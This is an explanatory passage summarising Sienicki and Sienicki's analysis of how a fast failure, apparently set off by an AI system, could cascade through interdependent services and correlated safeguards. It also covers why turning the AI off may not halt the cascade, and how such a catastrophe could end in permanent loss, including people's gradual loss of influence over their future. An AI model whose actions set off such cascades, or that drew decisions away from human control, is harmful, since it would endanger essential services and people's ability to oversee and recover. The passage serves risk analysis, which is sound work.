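In Sienicki and Sienicki's account, a fast local failure would become a disaster for civilisation only if essential services depended on one another in ways that spread the failure, and the safeguards between them failed. Later failures can then make earlier ones harder to deal with. For example, engineers need phones to coordinate repairs to the grid, but the phone network needs electricity. People may still have the equipment and knowledge for a repair but be unable to bring them together.

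Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating safeguards as independent. Suppose a failure has to get past four safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all four fail together one time in 10,000. But if they all rely on the same communications network, and that network is down one time in a hundred, the risk is at least a hundred times as high.

Turning off the AI system that started the failure could prevent that system from doing further harm, but it might not stop the failure by then, because other people and machines may already have acted on what the system did. A single action could set off failures that continue through ordinary dependencies without any AI taking part.

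Even a disaster on this scale would not necessarily be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the two questions:

probability of permanent loss through a catastrophe = probability of the catastrophe × probability that it ends in permanent loss

They define permanent loss as human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, or a lasting loss of people's influence over their future. They give no numbers for either probability. They also caution that a society's failure to recover by a certain date does not prove that it never will. People might permanently lose influence without a fast cascade, by gradually handing over decisions until they no longer had the skills or institutions to take them back.

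To cause permanent loss, a fast cascade would have to reach the people and equipment that could restart the failed systems. The Iberian grid restarted partly on electricity from France and Morocco, which still had power. To prevent such a recovery, a worldwide cascade would have to leave no neighbours with power, or destroy so much that any help would come too late.
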